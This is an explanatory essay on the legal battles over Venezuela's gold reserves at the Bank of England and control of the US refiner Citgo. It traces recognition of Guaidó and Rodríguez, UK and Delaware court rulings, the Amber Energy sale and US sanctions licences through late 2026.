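In 2018, before Britain took sides between the two presidents, the Bank of England refused a request to withdraw part of the gold, citing rules against money laundering, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*, instead traces the refusal to early 2019, when Britain stopped treating Maduro as president. Both accounts may be right, since the change in recognition could have given the Bank a second, stronger reason to refuse.

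On 26 January 2019 Britain and several European Union countries gave Maduro eight days to call new elections. He did not, and on 4 February the foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, recognised Guaidó as interim president "until credible presidential elections can be held". This was an exception to Britain's 1980 policy of recognising only states. Sir Alan Duncan, a Foreign Office minister, gave two reasons for it. He thought the National Assembly had followed the constitution when it declared the presidency vacant after the "deeply flawed" election of 2018. He also called the circumstances exceptional, because 3.6 million people had fled a government that held on to power through electoral malpractice and repression.

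In practice Britain continued to deal with Maduro's officials: the British ambassador stayed in Caracas and Maduro's ambassador stayed in London. The Foreign Office refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative, Vanessa Neumann, although she had contact with ministers. The United States, by contrast, had accepted Guaidó's envoy.

Maduro had appointed Calixto Ortega president of the central bank in June 2018, but the Assembly had declared that appointment unconstitutional. On 5 February 2019 the Assembly passed a "Transition Statute", which allowed the interim president to name ad hoc boards for state bodies and a special attorney general to represent them abroad. On 18 July Guaidó named an ad hoc board for the central bank, whose sole task was to deal with foreign institutions about the reserves, including the gold. A week later the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, Venezuela's highest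 court, declared the board's appointment void.

Ortega later told the High Court that his board ran the bank day to day and that Guaidó's board had no control over it. Guaidó's lawyers did not challenge his statement, and did not need to for the purposes of the lawsuit.

### Two lawsuits and two questions

Deutsche Bank went to court first. It had made a gold swap with the central bank, a deal in which one side hands over gold for cash and the two later reverse the exchange. When the swap ended in 2019, Deutsche Bank owed about $120 million and received conflicting instructions about paying it. In May it asked an English judge to appoint receivers, neutral people who hold money until a court decides who should have it, and it transferred the $120 million to them.

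The Bank of England kept the gold, and on 14 May 2020 Ortega's board sued it in the name of Venezuela's central bank for refusing to follow the board's orders. The board asked for a quick trial because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Five days later the Bank of England asked the judge to decide which board it was authorised to obey. This stakeholder application was much like the interpleader that Wells Fargo could have used in 1949. Mr Justice Teare paused the claim against the Bank and made the members of both boards parties, so that the two boards would argue against each other.

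At the request of Guaidó's board, and against the objections of Maduro's, the judges first took up two preliminary questions:

- Whom did the British government recognise as president of Venezuela, and did its answer bind the judges?
- Could an English judge examine whether Guaidó's appointments were valid in Venezuelan law, or did the judge have to accept them without inquiry?

This choice of questions favoured Guaidó, because neither required evidence about who actually governed. Teare answered both in favour of Guaidó's board in July 2020, and the Court of Appeal overturned his decision in October. No judge had made any finding about effective control when the case reached the UK Supreme Court, which ruled on 20 December 2021.

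### One voice

Under the "one voice" rule, English judges treat the British government's express recognition of a foreign government or head of state as conclusive. In a 1939 case about a Spanish ship during the civil war, Lord Atkin said, "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter." Lord Eldon had already said in *City of Berne v Bank of England* (1804), which arose from the revolution in Switzerland, that the courts could not take notice of a foreign government that Britain had not recognised.

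A letter from a ministry can settle a question in court even when witnesses could help to answer it. In a 1924 case, Lord Sumner explained that such a letter was simply the best evidence available. Lord Lloyd-Jones, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment for all five justices, rejected this explanation. In his view, the judge is asking whom Britain recognises, not who governs Venezuela. Recognition is the ministers' own act, so only they can say whether they have done it. The rule therefore does not require a judge to pretend that Guaidó was running the country.

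A High Court judge had written to the foreign secretary in February 2020, asking whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and as its head of government. Hugo Shorter, a Foreign Office director, replied in March, quoting Hunt's statement of February 2019 and confirming that it was still the government's position.

The Court of Appeal thought this left room for doubt. Lord Justice Males accepted that Britain regarded Guaidó as the person entitled to be president (president *de jure*), but thought Britain might still recognise Maduro as the person who actually exercised the president's powers (president *de facto*). Britain had recognised two rival authorities in this way in the 1930s, when Italy occupied Ethiopia and during the Spanish Civil War. Males also pointed to the two ambassadors who had kept their posts. He wanted a judge to put further questions to the Foreign Office.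 Maduro's board relied on cases from the 1930s to argue that the *de facto* president should prevail.

Lord Lloyd-Jones found the statement unambiguous, because the judge had asked who was president, the Foreign Office had named Guaidó, and a country has only one president. He said judges should not question such a statement by examining embassies and diplomatic contacts, because they would then be working out foreign policy for themselves. For the same reason he criticised the appeal judges in a 2020 dispute over Libya's sovereign wealth fund, who had relied partly on diplomatic relations to decide which government Britain recognised. By the time he ruled, the foreign secretary had also intervened in the Venezuelan case and confirmed that Britain had not recognised Maduro as head of state since 4 February 2019, "whether de facto or de jure".

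Lord Lloyd-Jones's reading fitted the government's wording better than Males's did, although it fitted British conduct less well. It is also easier to apply, because a bank can read a minister's statement but cannot easily tell what an ambassador's continued presence means. But it lets ministers continue ordinary diplomatic business with a ruler while denying him his country's reserves through a statement to a judge.

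### Official acts of a foreign state

Recognising Guaidó as president did not establish that he could appoint the central bank's board. Maduro's lawyers argued that the Transition Statute was void and, in any case, did not cover the central bank. Guaidó's lawyers replied that an English judge could not consider whether the appointments were lawful.

They relied on the foreign act of state rule. An English judge will not decide whether a foreign government's official act was lawful under that country's own law, if the act took place in that country. A similar rule protects foreign legislation. Both rules exist out of respect for other states' independence, since a judge in London should not supervise how ministers in Caracas use their powers.

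In 1848 the House of Lords refused to examine the appointment of a guardian over the property of the deposed Duke of Brunswick, "whether it be according to law or not according to law". In 1929 appeal judges applied the same rule against Princess Paley Olga, whose property revolutionaries had seized in Russia, and held that she would lose even if no Soviet decree justified the seizure. In 2017 two senior judges, Lord Neuberger and Lord Mance, doubted whether the rule should protect a government that breaks its own law. Lord Lloyd-Jones later settled the question by holding that it does, subject to exceptions such as grave violations of human rights.

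Maduro's lawyers argued that the rule covered seizures of property but not appointments. Lord Lloyd-Jones saw no reason for the distinction, and noted that the Duke of Brunswick's case had concerned an appointment. The lawyers also argued that Guaidó's decrees were aimed at the Bank of England in London, and so were not acts within Venezuela. Lord Lloyd-Jones answered that Guaidó had issued them in Caracas and that they changed the leadership of a Venezuelan institution.

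This answer is a little strained, since the ad hoc board existed only to deal with assets abroad and took over nothing in Caracas. But the alternative would cause more trouble. Every central bank governor signs for reserves held in other countries, so if an effect abroad were enough to remove the rule's protection, any custodian could demand proof that a governor's appointment complied with the constitution of the governor's country.

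The justices did not give Guaidó's board a complete victory, because Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had declared the appointments void. The act of state rule stops English judges from interfering in another state's affairs, but a judge who follows that state's own courts is not interfering. Lord Lloyd-Jones gave the example of an American president's order that the US Supreme Court has struck down. An English judge could give effect to the court's ruling without passing judgment on the president.

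So the justices sent the case back to a High Court judge to decide whether to recognise the Tribunal's judgments in England. The judge could not give effect to any judgment to the extent that it depended on the view that Guaidó was not president, because that would contradict the British government.

### The Venezuelan judgments

Mrs Justice Cockerill heard the case over four days in July 2022. Maduro's board relied on ten judgments of the Tribunal. She put aside five, on such matters as the Transition Statute and the legal status of the central bank, because they did not expressly annul Guaidó's appointments. She refused to recognise the other five, which did annul them.

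Her main reason was that a foreign judgment normally binds only the people who took part in the case, and neither Guaidó nor his appointees had done so. A few judgments, called judgments *in rem*, bind everyone because they settle the status of a person or thing. A divorce is one example, and a ruling on who owns a ship can be another. Maduro's lawyers argued that the Tribunal's judgments had much the same effect because Venezuelan law made them binding on everyone.

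Cockerill disagreed, partly on the evidence of Allan Brewer-Carías, one of the main drafters of the Venezuelan constitution. He told her that these judgments bound everyone in Venezuela, not everyone in the world. She also followed an English case about an Antonov aircraft that a Dutch court had ordered to be sold. The judge had refused, with some reluctance, to treat the Dutch order as a judgment *in rem*, because Dutch law, like Venezuelan law, had no such category.

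Cockerill added that the judgments would have failed anyway, because they assumed that Maduro was president and Guaidó a private citizen usurping his powers, the opposite of the British position. Maduro's lawyers said that the Tribunal had a separate reason for annulling the appointments. In 2016 it had declared everything the Assembly did void, because the Assembly had sworn in four deputies whose election the Tribunal had suspended. Cockerill did not accept that this reason was separate. Guaidó's claim to be president came through the Assembly, so the Tribunal could not reject the Assembly's acts without rejecting his claim.

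The procedure was also unfair. The Tribunal had not told Guaidó, his board or his special attorneys general about the proceedings, and it had heard no argument on their behalf. An expert for Maduro's side said the Tribunal would have ignored them anyway, because it considered them to have no legal status. Cockerill found this "bordering on 'Through the Looking Glass'" and held that the denial of a fair hearing was flagrant.

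The unfairness is the most persuasive of her reasons because it does not depend on British foreign policy. If Britain changed its position on the presidency, her objection under the one voice rule would weaken, but the lack of a hearing would still be a good reason to refuse recognition. Guaidó's lawyers also attacked the Tribunal's independence. In December 2015, after losing an election, the pro-government Assembly had appointed 13 of the Tribunal's 32 judges in the last days of its term. Cockerill dealt with that issue only briefly, since the outcome no longer depended on it.

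Her ruling did not release the gold, and she left open what formal declarations Guaidó's board should receive. A 2023 decision confirmed that English judges will not recognise foreign judgments that conflict with the UK government's stated view, as Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains. Maduro's side never overturned the rulings in favour of the ad hoc board, and IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that they were still in effect.

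### The recognised claimant disappears

On 30 December 2022 opposition deputies from the Assembly elected in 2015 voted to end the interim presidency, and Guaidó lost the post in January 2023. Britain had recognised him as president, but he no longer claimed to be. Maduro remained in power, and British ministers recognised nobody in Guaidó's place.

The ad hoc board's case had depended on ministers recognising Guaidó, Guaidó appointing the board, and English judges declining to question the appointment. The end of his presidency did not necessarily undo an appointment he had already made, but the board would need new members as existing ones left. When its chairman resigned in August 2020, Guaidó replaced him within four days. From 2023 there was no recognised president to do this, so a later appointment would need some other legal basis.

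Guaidó's departure did not give Maduro the gold either. If ministers make no statement about a government, a judge applies Mr Justice Hobhouse's list of factors from the Somali rice case, under which Maduro's control of the country would have counted heavily. But ministers can also say expressly that they do not recognise someone, and judges treat that as conclusive too. The one voice rule can therefore exclude a claimant even if ministers recognise no one else.

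The Bank of England therefore could not safely follow orders from anyone claiming to represent the gold's owner, though nobody disputed who the owner was. The rulings protected the Bank from Maduro's board, but paying out on the ad hoc board's orders carried new risks once the president who had appointed that board was gone.

### From Maduro's capture to the demand of October 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Maduro. Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president, became interim president. The United States recognised her in March, but Britain did not follow. In September a Foreign Office spokesperson repeated its "longstanding position of support for a democratic transition of power in Venezuela", The Jerusalem Post reported. The spokesperson also said that the government was not a party to the gold case, and that the courts and the Bank of England were independent of the government.

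That was accurate but left out the government's part in the case. The foreign secretary had intervened in the Supreme Court in 2021, and the justices had treated the government's statements as binding on the central question. Ministers cannot order the Bank to release the gold, but if they expressly recognised Rodríguez, a judge would have to accept that she was president, and her central bank appointments would be much harder to contest.

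Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June. By 9 July they had killed 3,811 people, according to *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London* (Lopez, 2026). Rodríguez wrote to King Charles that week to ask for the gold. Recognition is formally a Crown power, but ministers exercise it, so the King could not grant her request on his own. The $1.95 billion in the headline was the old court valuation. At that day's gold price, the 31 tonnes were worth about $4.1 billion.

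In August, in US-supervised talks, Rodríguez's government and representatives of the 2015 Assembly agreed to recover the assets in England together and to have the use of those assets audited. The agreement also included a pledge to overhaul the judiciary, whose highest court had issued the judgments that the English courts refused to recognise. Ramón López, a member of the Assembly's delegation, denied that the opposition was trading the gold for changes to that court.

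López also said that the gold would pass through accounts at the US Treasury and that international firms would audit spending on housing, health centres and schools. The agreement had already been reached, but the route through the Treasury was only planned. American officials had managed Venezuela's oil revenue in a similar way since January.

A different plan emerged on 18 September, when the Financial Times reported that the two sides were close to a deal to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, including for reconstruction, but could not sell it immediately. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which relied on four unnamed people.

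The Bank of England told Reuters that it could not act until the parties went back to court and obtained a further order on who had authority over the account. An agreement in Caracas or Washington cannot remove that requirement, but it could make the order much easier to obtain. If both boards signed the same instruction and asked a judge to approve it, the Bank would run little risk, because whichever board had authority would have consented. The rival Libyan chambers solved a similar problem in 2024 by accepting the same governor. In the Venezuelan case, a judge would probably want to know whether the people who negotiated for the 2015 Assembly could also commit the ad hoc board, which is the actual party to the lawsuit.

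Moving the gold to New York would also make American recognition matter instead of British. Judges in London follow British ministers on recognition, and those ministers had not recognised Rodríguez. The United States already had, and a section 25B certificate could protect the Federal Reserve Bank if it followed her government's orders. She would have a stronger claim to give orders about the gold, but would depend more on continued American goodwill.

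On 28 October Rodríguez again demanded the gold's return. "Enough with the excuses," she said, calling its retention "the theft of our gold", according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves* (De La Cruz, 2026), a Venezuelan state radio report, adds that she told the foreign ministry and the attorney general's office to start the necessary procedures. She also invoked the agreement with other political groups. Her impatience suggests that neither the Treasury plan nor the New York plan had made much progress. On 29 October Caracas still put the amount at the Bank of England at 31 tonnes, Martinez reported.

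### The charge of confiscation

Rodríguez's word "theft" is legally wrong, because nobody has ended the owner's right to the gold, as confiscation would. Even Guaidó's lawyers accepted that his appointments did not change who owned it. The Bank of England has never claimed to own the gold, and it asked a judge whose orders to follow.

Yet Venezuela lost something by being unable to use its gold for seven years. Maduro's board asked for a quick trial during the pandemic, and Rodríguez asked for the gold after earthquakes that killed thousands, but the gold paid for nothing either time. Venezuelans bore the loss, though they had no say in how Britain chose between the claimants. The 2018 refusal came before that choice, so the need to decide between two presidents cannot explain all of the delay.

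The rise in the gold price has hidden part of this cost. Maduro's government would have received about $2 billion if it had sold all the gold in 2020. The gold was worth about $4 billion in 2026, so on paper Venezuela gained about $2 billion because it could not sell. That was luck, since the price could have fallen. The gain also does not help people who needed medicine in 2020, although it is uncertain how much of the money Maduro's government would have spent on medicine.

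The case for withholding the gold was strongest between 2019 and 2022, when two boards were giving orders, Britain recognised the president who had appointed one of them, and a mistake could have cost the Bank billions. It weakened when the interim presidency ended, and again in August 2026, when the two Venezuelan sides agreed to recover the gold together. Since then, the Bank's need for a court order has justified going to court promptly but not keeping the gold indefinitely.

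There is still a serious argument against handing over the gold without conditions. Rodríguez had served as Maduro's vice-president and had not won a presidential election. The transfer would give her government about $4 billion before voters could choose another. The audits agreed in August partly address this concern, as would limits on selling the gold. British ministers could help by telling the judge whether they recognise her, or by saying they take no position and leaving the judge to apply Hobhouse's test. Their recognition of Guaidó decided much of the case in 2021, so they can hardly treat the gold now as a matter for the Bank and the courts alone.

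## Ownership through companies: the dispute over Citgo

The Bank of England needs a single valid order to move Venezuela's gold in London. The Venezuelan state owns Citgo Petroleum, an oil refiner in Houston, through a chain of companies, and controls it by choosing their directors. Juan Guaidó's side replaced those directors within weeks of American recognition in 2019. Delcy Rodríguez's government won American recognition in March 2026, but by early December it had apparently still not put its own people in charge.

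### From the Republic to the refineries

Four shareholdings connect the Venezuelan state to Citgo's refineries:

1. The Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela owns all of Petróleos de Venezuela, S.A. (PDVSA), the national oil company, as the constitution requires.
2. PDVSA owns all of PDV Holding, a Delaware company.
3. PDV Holding owns Citgo Holding, also a Delaware company.
4. Citgo Holding owns Citgo Petroleum, the eighth-largest refiner in the United States, according to a March 2026 report by Psaledakis for Reuters.

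A company's shareholders elect its directors, who appoint its managers. A sole shareholder can elect the directors by signing a single page. If a new president in Caracas names a new PDVSA board in the morning, that board can sign a page replacing PDV Holding's directors. The new directors can do the same at Citgo Holding, whose new directors can then replace the board of Citgo Petroleum. By evening, before most refinery workers have noticed any change, Citgo could have a new board with the power to dismiss the chief executive and change who can sign for the company's bank accounts.

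When two people claim the presidency, each can name a PDVSA board, and each board can produce the same three pages of paperwork. Citgo's bank then faces the same problem as a custodian that receives two conflicting orders.

Maduro could not settle the dispute by force, because the refineries, the staff and the courts with power over the three lower companies were all in the United States. His choice of manager also depended on American officials, who before the 2019 sanctions had refused Asdrúbal Chávez a visa to run Citgo, as Buitrago reported for Reuters.

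### The change of boards in 2019

The certificate that Guaidó received from the Secretary of State in January 2019 covered bank accounts but not shares, so the opposition used company law to take control of Citgo.

The National Assembly's Transition Statute required Guaidó to name an ad hoc board for PDVSA, as he later did for the central bank. *Foreign Relations Law*, a 2024 case comment in the Harvard Law Review, cites the resolution that gave this board the functions of both PDVSA's shareholders' meeting and its directors. Maduro's appointees kept the oil fields, offices and staff, so the ad hoc board ran nothing in Venezuela, but in Delaware it could act as PDV Holding's only shareholder. Citgo had new directors by the end of February, according to Argus Media's *Citgo share fight continues in appellate court*.

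Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had already struck down the statute and Guaidó's PDVSA appointments on 14 February. Directors from Maduro's side then asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to declare that they were still the lawful boards of the three American companies. They lost the case, *Jiménez v. Palacios*, in 2019, and Delaware's supreme court upheld the ruling in 2020. The Chancery judge described the Supreme Tribunal as "packed" with judges reportedly loyal to Maduro.

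As in the later English rulings on the gold, the judges followed their own government's recognition of Guaidó and declined to examine whether the ad hoc board's appointment complied with Venezuelan law. The board therefore had authority to act for PDVSA, and the directors it had chosen were lawful. A federal appeals court took the same view of the board's appointment in 2023, in a separate PDVSA lawsuit. The opposition gained far more in Delaware than in London, because its directors could run a large business while the gold stayed in London.

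When Guaidó's interim presidency ended in January 2023, the US State Department said it still recognised the Assembly elected in 2015 as Venezuela's last democratic institution. PDVSA's ad hoc board therefore still had the backing of a body that the United States recognised.

Sanctions also protected the arrangement. An American order of August 2019 blocked the property of the Venezuelan government, so nobody could deal in it without permission from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. Applied strictly, the sanctions would have stopped Citgo from trading, so OFAC's *General License No. 7C* authorised dealings with PDV Holding, Citgo Holding and their subsidiaries, with limits on which Venezuelan state bodies could take part. Citgo could go on buying crude oil and selling petrol, but anyone who wanted to take its parent's shares needed separate permission, which neither Maduro's government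 nor Venezuela's creditors could get.

### Why the state's creditors could claim Citgo

The creditors' claims went back to the presidency of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor. On 25 October 2010 Chávez announced on television that he was expropriating the glass company Owens-Illinois. He signed the decree the next morning, and soldiers arrived at the factory later that day. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won $1.2 billion in arbitration after losing its rights to the Las Cristinas gold deposit, according to Argus Media's *Ruling affirms Citgo risk to Venezuelan debts*.

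The companies had claims against the Republic, but the valuable property in the United States belonged to PDVSA. The law normally treats a company and its owner as separate persons. If a baker owes you money, you may be able to take her shares in a delivery firm, but you cannot take the firm's van. American judges start from the same presumption for companies owned by foreign states.

Courts make an exception when a state controls a company so extensively that the two are in effect one. The company is then the state's "alter ego", and creditors can collect the state's debts from the company's property. The test comes from a 1983 US Supreme Court decision about a Cuban state bank, which lawyers call *Bancec*. Judges consider factors such as who benefits from the company's profits, how far officials manage its daily business, and whether keeping the two separate would let the state use American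 courts while escaping its obligations.

The creditors had to overcome only one legal separation in the chain of ownership, the one between the Republic and PDVSA. If PDVSA was the Republic's alter ego, a Delaware court could order the sale of PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding to pay the Republic's debts, because PDV Holding is a Delaware company. The refineries would still belong to Citgo, but the buyer of the shares would get the right to choose PDV Holding's directors and, through them, the leadership of the companies below it.

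Crystallex won on this argument, with strong evidence, in the Delaware federal court in 2018. Chávez's government had dismissed nearly 40 per cent of PDVSA's employees in 2003 for opposing it, and PDVSA workers had later heard that they would lose their jobs unless they voted in the election that kept Maduro in power. The Third Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2019. By then the United States had recognised Guaidó, so his side had to defend a company it had never run inside Venezuela against debts Chávez had created.

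### The opposition's control becomes evidence

Owens-Illinois's European subsidiary and five other companies, with claims of $2.7 billion, tried to repeat Crystallex's success. The district judge required them to prove again that PDVSA was the state's alter ego, rather than rely on the earlier finding, because PDVSA was now under different control and a new legal regime.

This gave the opposition a chance to save Citgo, if it could show that PDVSA had become independent of the state. But the opposition had taken over PDVSA's affairs abroad to keep them away from Maduro. The Assembly had created the board that ran them, and Guaidó had chosen its members. Owners normally name a company's directors, and that alone should not make the company liable for its owner's debts. Still, politicians had created this board to win a political struggle, so it was a poor example of an independent board.

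The judge looked mainly at the Guaidó government's conduct, since it was the only government the United States recognised. He concluded in 2023 that it too exercised "extensive direction and control over PDVSA", so the steps that had kept Citgo from Maduro's control helped creditors to reach it.

The Third Circuit agreed with the result later that year in *OI European Group v. Venezuela*, but it treated everything that both Guaidó and Maduro did to PDVSA as Venezuela's conduct. The law on foreign states' immunity refers to a "foreign state", not a foreign government, and the judges drew on the principle in *Guaranty Trust*, the Russian deposit case, that a state continues when its government changes. The evidence included Maduro's March 2019 order to move PDVSA's European office from Lisbon to Moscow and his officials' use of the company's aircraft.

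*Foreign Relations Law* criticises this method. The President had stated that Maduro's government was no longer Venezuela's, yet the judges gave its orders weight as acts of the Venezuelan state, even when they contradicted laws of the government the President recognised. According to the comment, this undermines the President's exclusive power over recognition.

The criticism is only partly convincing. A judge can find that Maduro controlled PDVSA's aircraft without accepting that he had any right to them, and the alter ego test is largely about facts. But the judges also relied on a decree that Maduro issued a year after losing American recognition, which is harder to justify. The result was also odd, because Maduro's treatment of an office in Lisbon helped creditors take a Texan refiner whose boards he could no longer appoint. Relying on Maduro's acts did not decide the case, however,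 because the judges added that Guaidó's acts alone would have met the test. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

An exiled or partial government has to control a state company closely to keep it from its rival, but under the decision, closer control makes it easier for the state's creditors to seize the company. If the acts of successive governments all count as the state's own, a new government cannot free PDVSA from the finding just by taking office.

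### The sale to Amber Energy

Judge Leonard Stark appointed an officer, called a special master, to auction the shares of PDV Holding on the court's behalf. Gold Reserve, a mining company and one of Venezuela's creditors, at first had an agreement to buy them. Stark ended that agreement and let the special master sign one with Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott Investment Management. He approved the sale on 25 November 2025 in *CITGO Opinion* (2025).

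Amber's offer was worth about $8.5 billion in total, according to Steptoe's *key developments in crystallex helms burton litigation and various important cases*. About $5.86 billion would go to the creditors in the auction, which is why the offer is usually put at $5.9 billion. A further $500 million was additional consideration for creditors, and $2.125 billion would fund a settlement with holders of a separate PDVSA bond that had come due in 2020.

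Those bondholders mattered because PDVSA had pledged 50.1 per cent of Citgo Holding as security for their bonds. Citgo Holding is one level below PDV Holding, whose shares were being auctioned. If Amber bought PDV Holding without settling with the bondholders, and they then took the pledged shares, Amber would be left with only 49.9 per cent of Citgo Holding and the bondholders could outvote it. In 2019 that 49.9 per cent was also pledged, as security for a $1.5 billion loan from the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

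The ad hoc board had argued in New York that the bonds were invalid because nobody had properly authorised them. A federal judge rejected that argument in September 2025. The bondholders obtained a judgment for $2.8 billion, so Amber's settlement would give them about 76 cents on the dollar. Argus Media reported that the settlement was a key reason Stark chose Amber, especially after the New York ruling. PDVSA appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, and the appeal was still pending in March 2026.

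The ad hoc board also announced an appeal against the Citgo sale, which it said "has been marked by deficiencies and irregularities", according to Bloomberg Law's *PDVSA Ad Hoc Board To Appeal Delaware Court Ruling on Citgo Sale* (2025). The board said, correctly, that Citgo remained safe until OFAC authorised the sale. Stark could decide who had won the auction, but Amber could not take the shares without a specific licence, which OFAC grants for one named transaction.

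OFAC also held off the bondholders by repeatedly postponing the date they could enforce their security. It had revised the licence so often that the September 2026 version was numbered 5Z, CiudadCCS reported in *OFAC emite Licencia 5Z y mantiene blindada la filial Citgo*. In November OFAC extended the protection again, to 18 December, according to *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026* (Farnetano, 2026).

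### Recognition without an answer about the lawyers

When Rodríguez replaced Maduro in January 2026, Magistrate Judge Sarah Netburn in New York was handling several cases in which rival lawyers claimed to represent Venezuelan state companies. On 12 January she asked the US government which of them had authority.

The government replied on 11 March and enclosed a letter from Ambassador Michael Kozak of the State Department. Kozak wrote that the United States was recognising Rodríguez "as the sole Head of State, able to take action on behalf of ...". But the government declined to give an opinion on which lawyers could represent the state companies, and said the facts behind that dispute had "changed substantially" since it arose. Shanmugam (2026), a lawyer on the bondholders' side, attached the reply to a letter he sent to the Second Circuit on 13 March.

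If Rodríguez alone acts for the Republic, the chain of ownership suggests that she can name PDVSA's board, which can then hire the company's lawyers. *Jiménez v. Palacios* would seem to favour her for the same reason it favoured Guaidó. The government may have left that conclusion to the judge to avoid committing itself. Recognition also came with a warning that sanctions would continue. Kozak wrote that officials would "continue to closely scrutinize transactions with the interim authorities" and would use the President's emergency economic powers.

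Before any ruling on the lawyers, Shanmugam also challenged the 2015 Assembly, which had filed a brief in the bond appeal on the Republic's behalf. He argued that it no longer spoke for the Republic and that its views now deserved little or no weight. He added that American judges had much less reason to treat its resolutions as official acts they must respect. This second argument goes further, because a change of government plainly affects who may file a brief today but does not obviously reduce the effect of what a legislature resolved years earlier. *Guaranty Trust* is a reason for caution about letting new recognition undo old acts.

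José Cárdenas, a lobbyist for PDVSA's ad hoc board, circulated Shanmugam's letter the same day, commenting that the bondholders were "going for the kill in the courts". He wrote that his side still did not know what recognition meant for the sanctions protecting Venezuelan assets abroad. He argued that surrendering Citgo to Rodríguez would damage American energy security and set back the transition to democracy. His predictions should be treated with caution because he was paid to defend the board, but his uncertainty about the sanctions was reasonable.

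### PDVSA names new directors

In the week of 17 March, PDVSA's board in Caracas confirmed Asdrúbal Chávez, who had no visa in 2019, as head of PDV Holding, Citgo Holding and Citgo Petroleum. It also named Nelson Ferrer, Alejandro Escarra and Ricardo Gómez as directors. Buitrago reported that Chávez and his team would need Treasury clearance to take over, and that it was unclear whether Rodríguez was seeking it.

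On 18 March OFAC broadly authorised American companies to do business with PDVSA, but said this did not cover the sale of Citgo-related shares, according to Global Sanctions' *US general licence authorises Venezuela PdVSA transactions* (2026). The next day OFAC extended Citgo's protection from creditors. PDVSA could therefore resume much of its ordinary business with Americans, but neither Chávez nor Amber could take Citgo.

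The opposition's board began preparing for its own closure. On 25 March the PDVSA Ad Hoc Board (2026) was still praising Citgo's results over the previous seven years and describing its duty to guard an asset of all Venezuelans. Eight days later its unpaid economic adviser met State Department officials about "an orderly transition and operational wind-down" of the board. *Supplemental Statement* (Garcia Osio, 2026), a disclosure that American law requires of people who lobby for foreign interests, records the meeting and the end of his work for the board on 31 May.

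Control of the litigation changed before control of the company did. Companies at different levels of the ownership chain can have separate lawyers. In an earlier appeal, a filing by PDVSA, PDV Holding and Citgo listed one firm for PDVSA and two others for its American subsidiaries. A change at the top may therefore replace one set of lawyers and leave the others in place.

In early June 2026, Crystallex asked the Third Circuit to make Venezuela's lawyers prove their authority, because the Republic had a new administration. Crystallex suspected a tactic to delay the sale. Law360's *Crystallex International Corp v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* reported on 11 June that Venezuela had hired the American firm Greenberg Traurig for the appeal. The judges then postponed the hearing by 60 days, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Grants Venezuela Extension In $5.8B Oil Shares Auction Appeal*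 (2026).

The aim of the appeal did not change when the new lawyers took it over. The ad hoc board had wanted to stop the sale so that the opposition could keep Citgo for Venezuela. Rodríguez's government also wanted to stop it, and had asked the Trump administration to leave Citgo in Venezuelan hands. Both wanted to defeat the creditors, but they disagreed about who should control the company afterwards.

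### The licence of 14 September

On 9 September Reuters reported that the opposition would soon lose control of Citgo because Rodríguez had begun preparing to take it back, according to La República's *Oposición venezolana perderá pronto el control de Citgo* (2026). Imdat Oner, a former Turkish diplomat in Venezuela, told the Miami radio station WLRN that the US administration had approved the change. In his view, "the Trump administration will now own Citgo" (*Venezuela ends opposition oversight of its US-based national oil subsidiary Citgo*).

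Events soon cast doubt on the reported approval. On 14 September OFAC issued *General License No. 52C*, a new version of its permission for business with PDVSA. The licence excludes any transaction "to affect or alter the governance" of PDV Holding, Citgo Holding or Citgo Petroleum, including the appointment or removal of a single director. The next day Mason (2026) reported in *Venezuela* that the Treasury had blocked Rodríguez's attempt to replace the opposition's board. The licence replaced a version only 18 days old and came five days after the Reuters report, so it was probably a response to her plans.

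The ban on changing directors comes from the underlying sanctions, not from the licence. OFAC has declined to lift the sanctions for this purpose, but it could still approve a particular change with a specific licence. Rodríguez could therefore take over Citgo without a new law or another decision on recognition if the Treasury granted that licence, which it is free to withhold.

The same licence allows PDVSA officials under sanctions to sign oil contracts with established American companies in their official capacity. An American company could therefore rely on a PDVSA executive's signature on a contract for a new drilling venture. But PDV Holding's lawyers and bankers in the United States could not safely act on a document he signed to name a new director of that company, even if nobody doubted that he represented PDVSA.

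Recognition determines who may give orders for Venezuela, while a licence determines whether people in the United States may carry out a particular order. The two usually come together, as they did for Guaidó in 2019, when OFAC let Citgo trade under the directors he had chosen. In 2026 Rodríguez had recognition, and the United States had also lifted its sanctions on her personally, as The Standard's *US lifts sanctions on Venezuela acting president opening door for assets control* reported. However, she still lacked permission to change Citgo's boards.

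One reasonable argument for withholding it, as with the gold, is that voters had not chosen her government, which the State Department itself described as a step toward an elected one. If new directors sold assets or took on debt, a later elected government might be unable to reverse it. Changing the boards during the appeal could also confuse the sale.

The arrangement is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the terms of her recognition. The United States told a judge that Rodríguez could act for Venezuela, then stopped her from doing what any company's owner may do. American officials also gained leverage over her, because they can offer the licence in return for other concessions, or refuse it. María Corina Machado, an opposition leader, was already criticising a deal made in late August that let the United States control much of Venezuela's oil reserves.

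Oner's remark about ownership goes too far, because PDVSA still owns the shares and the Treasury cannot collect Citgo's profits as a shareholder could. The Treasury can veto changes in Citgo's ownership and boards, which is a great deal of power but not the same as running the company.

### The appeal and the request to reopen the auction

The Third Circuit heard the challenge to the Amber sale on 21 October 2026. During more than two hours of argument, the judges appeared sceptical that an appearance of bias justified overturning the sale, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. Judges sometimes ask hard questions of the side they later support, so a hearing is a weak guide to the result.

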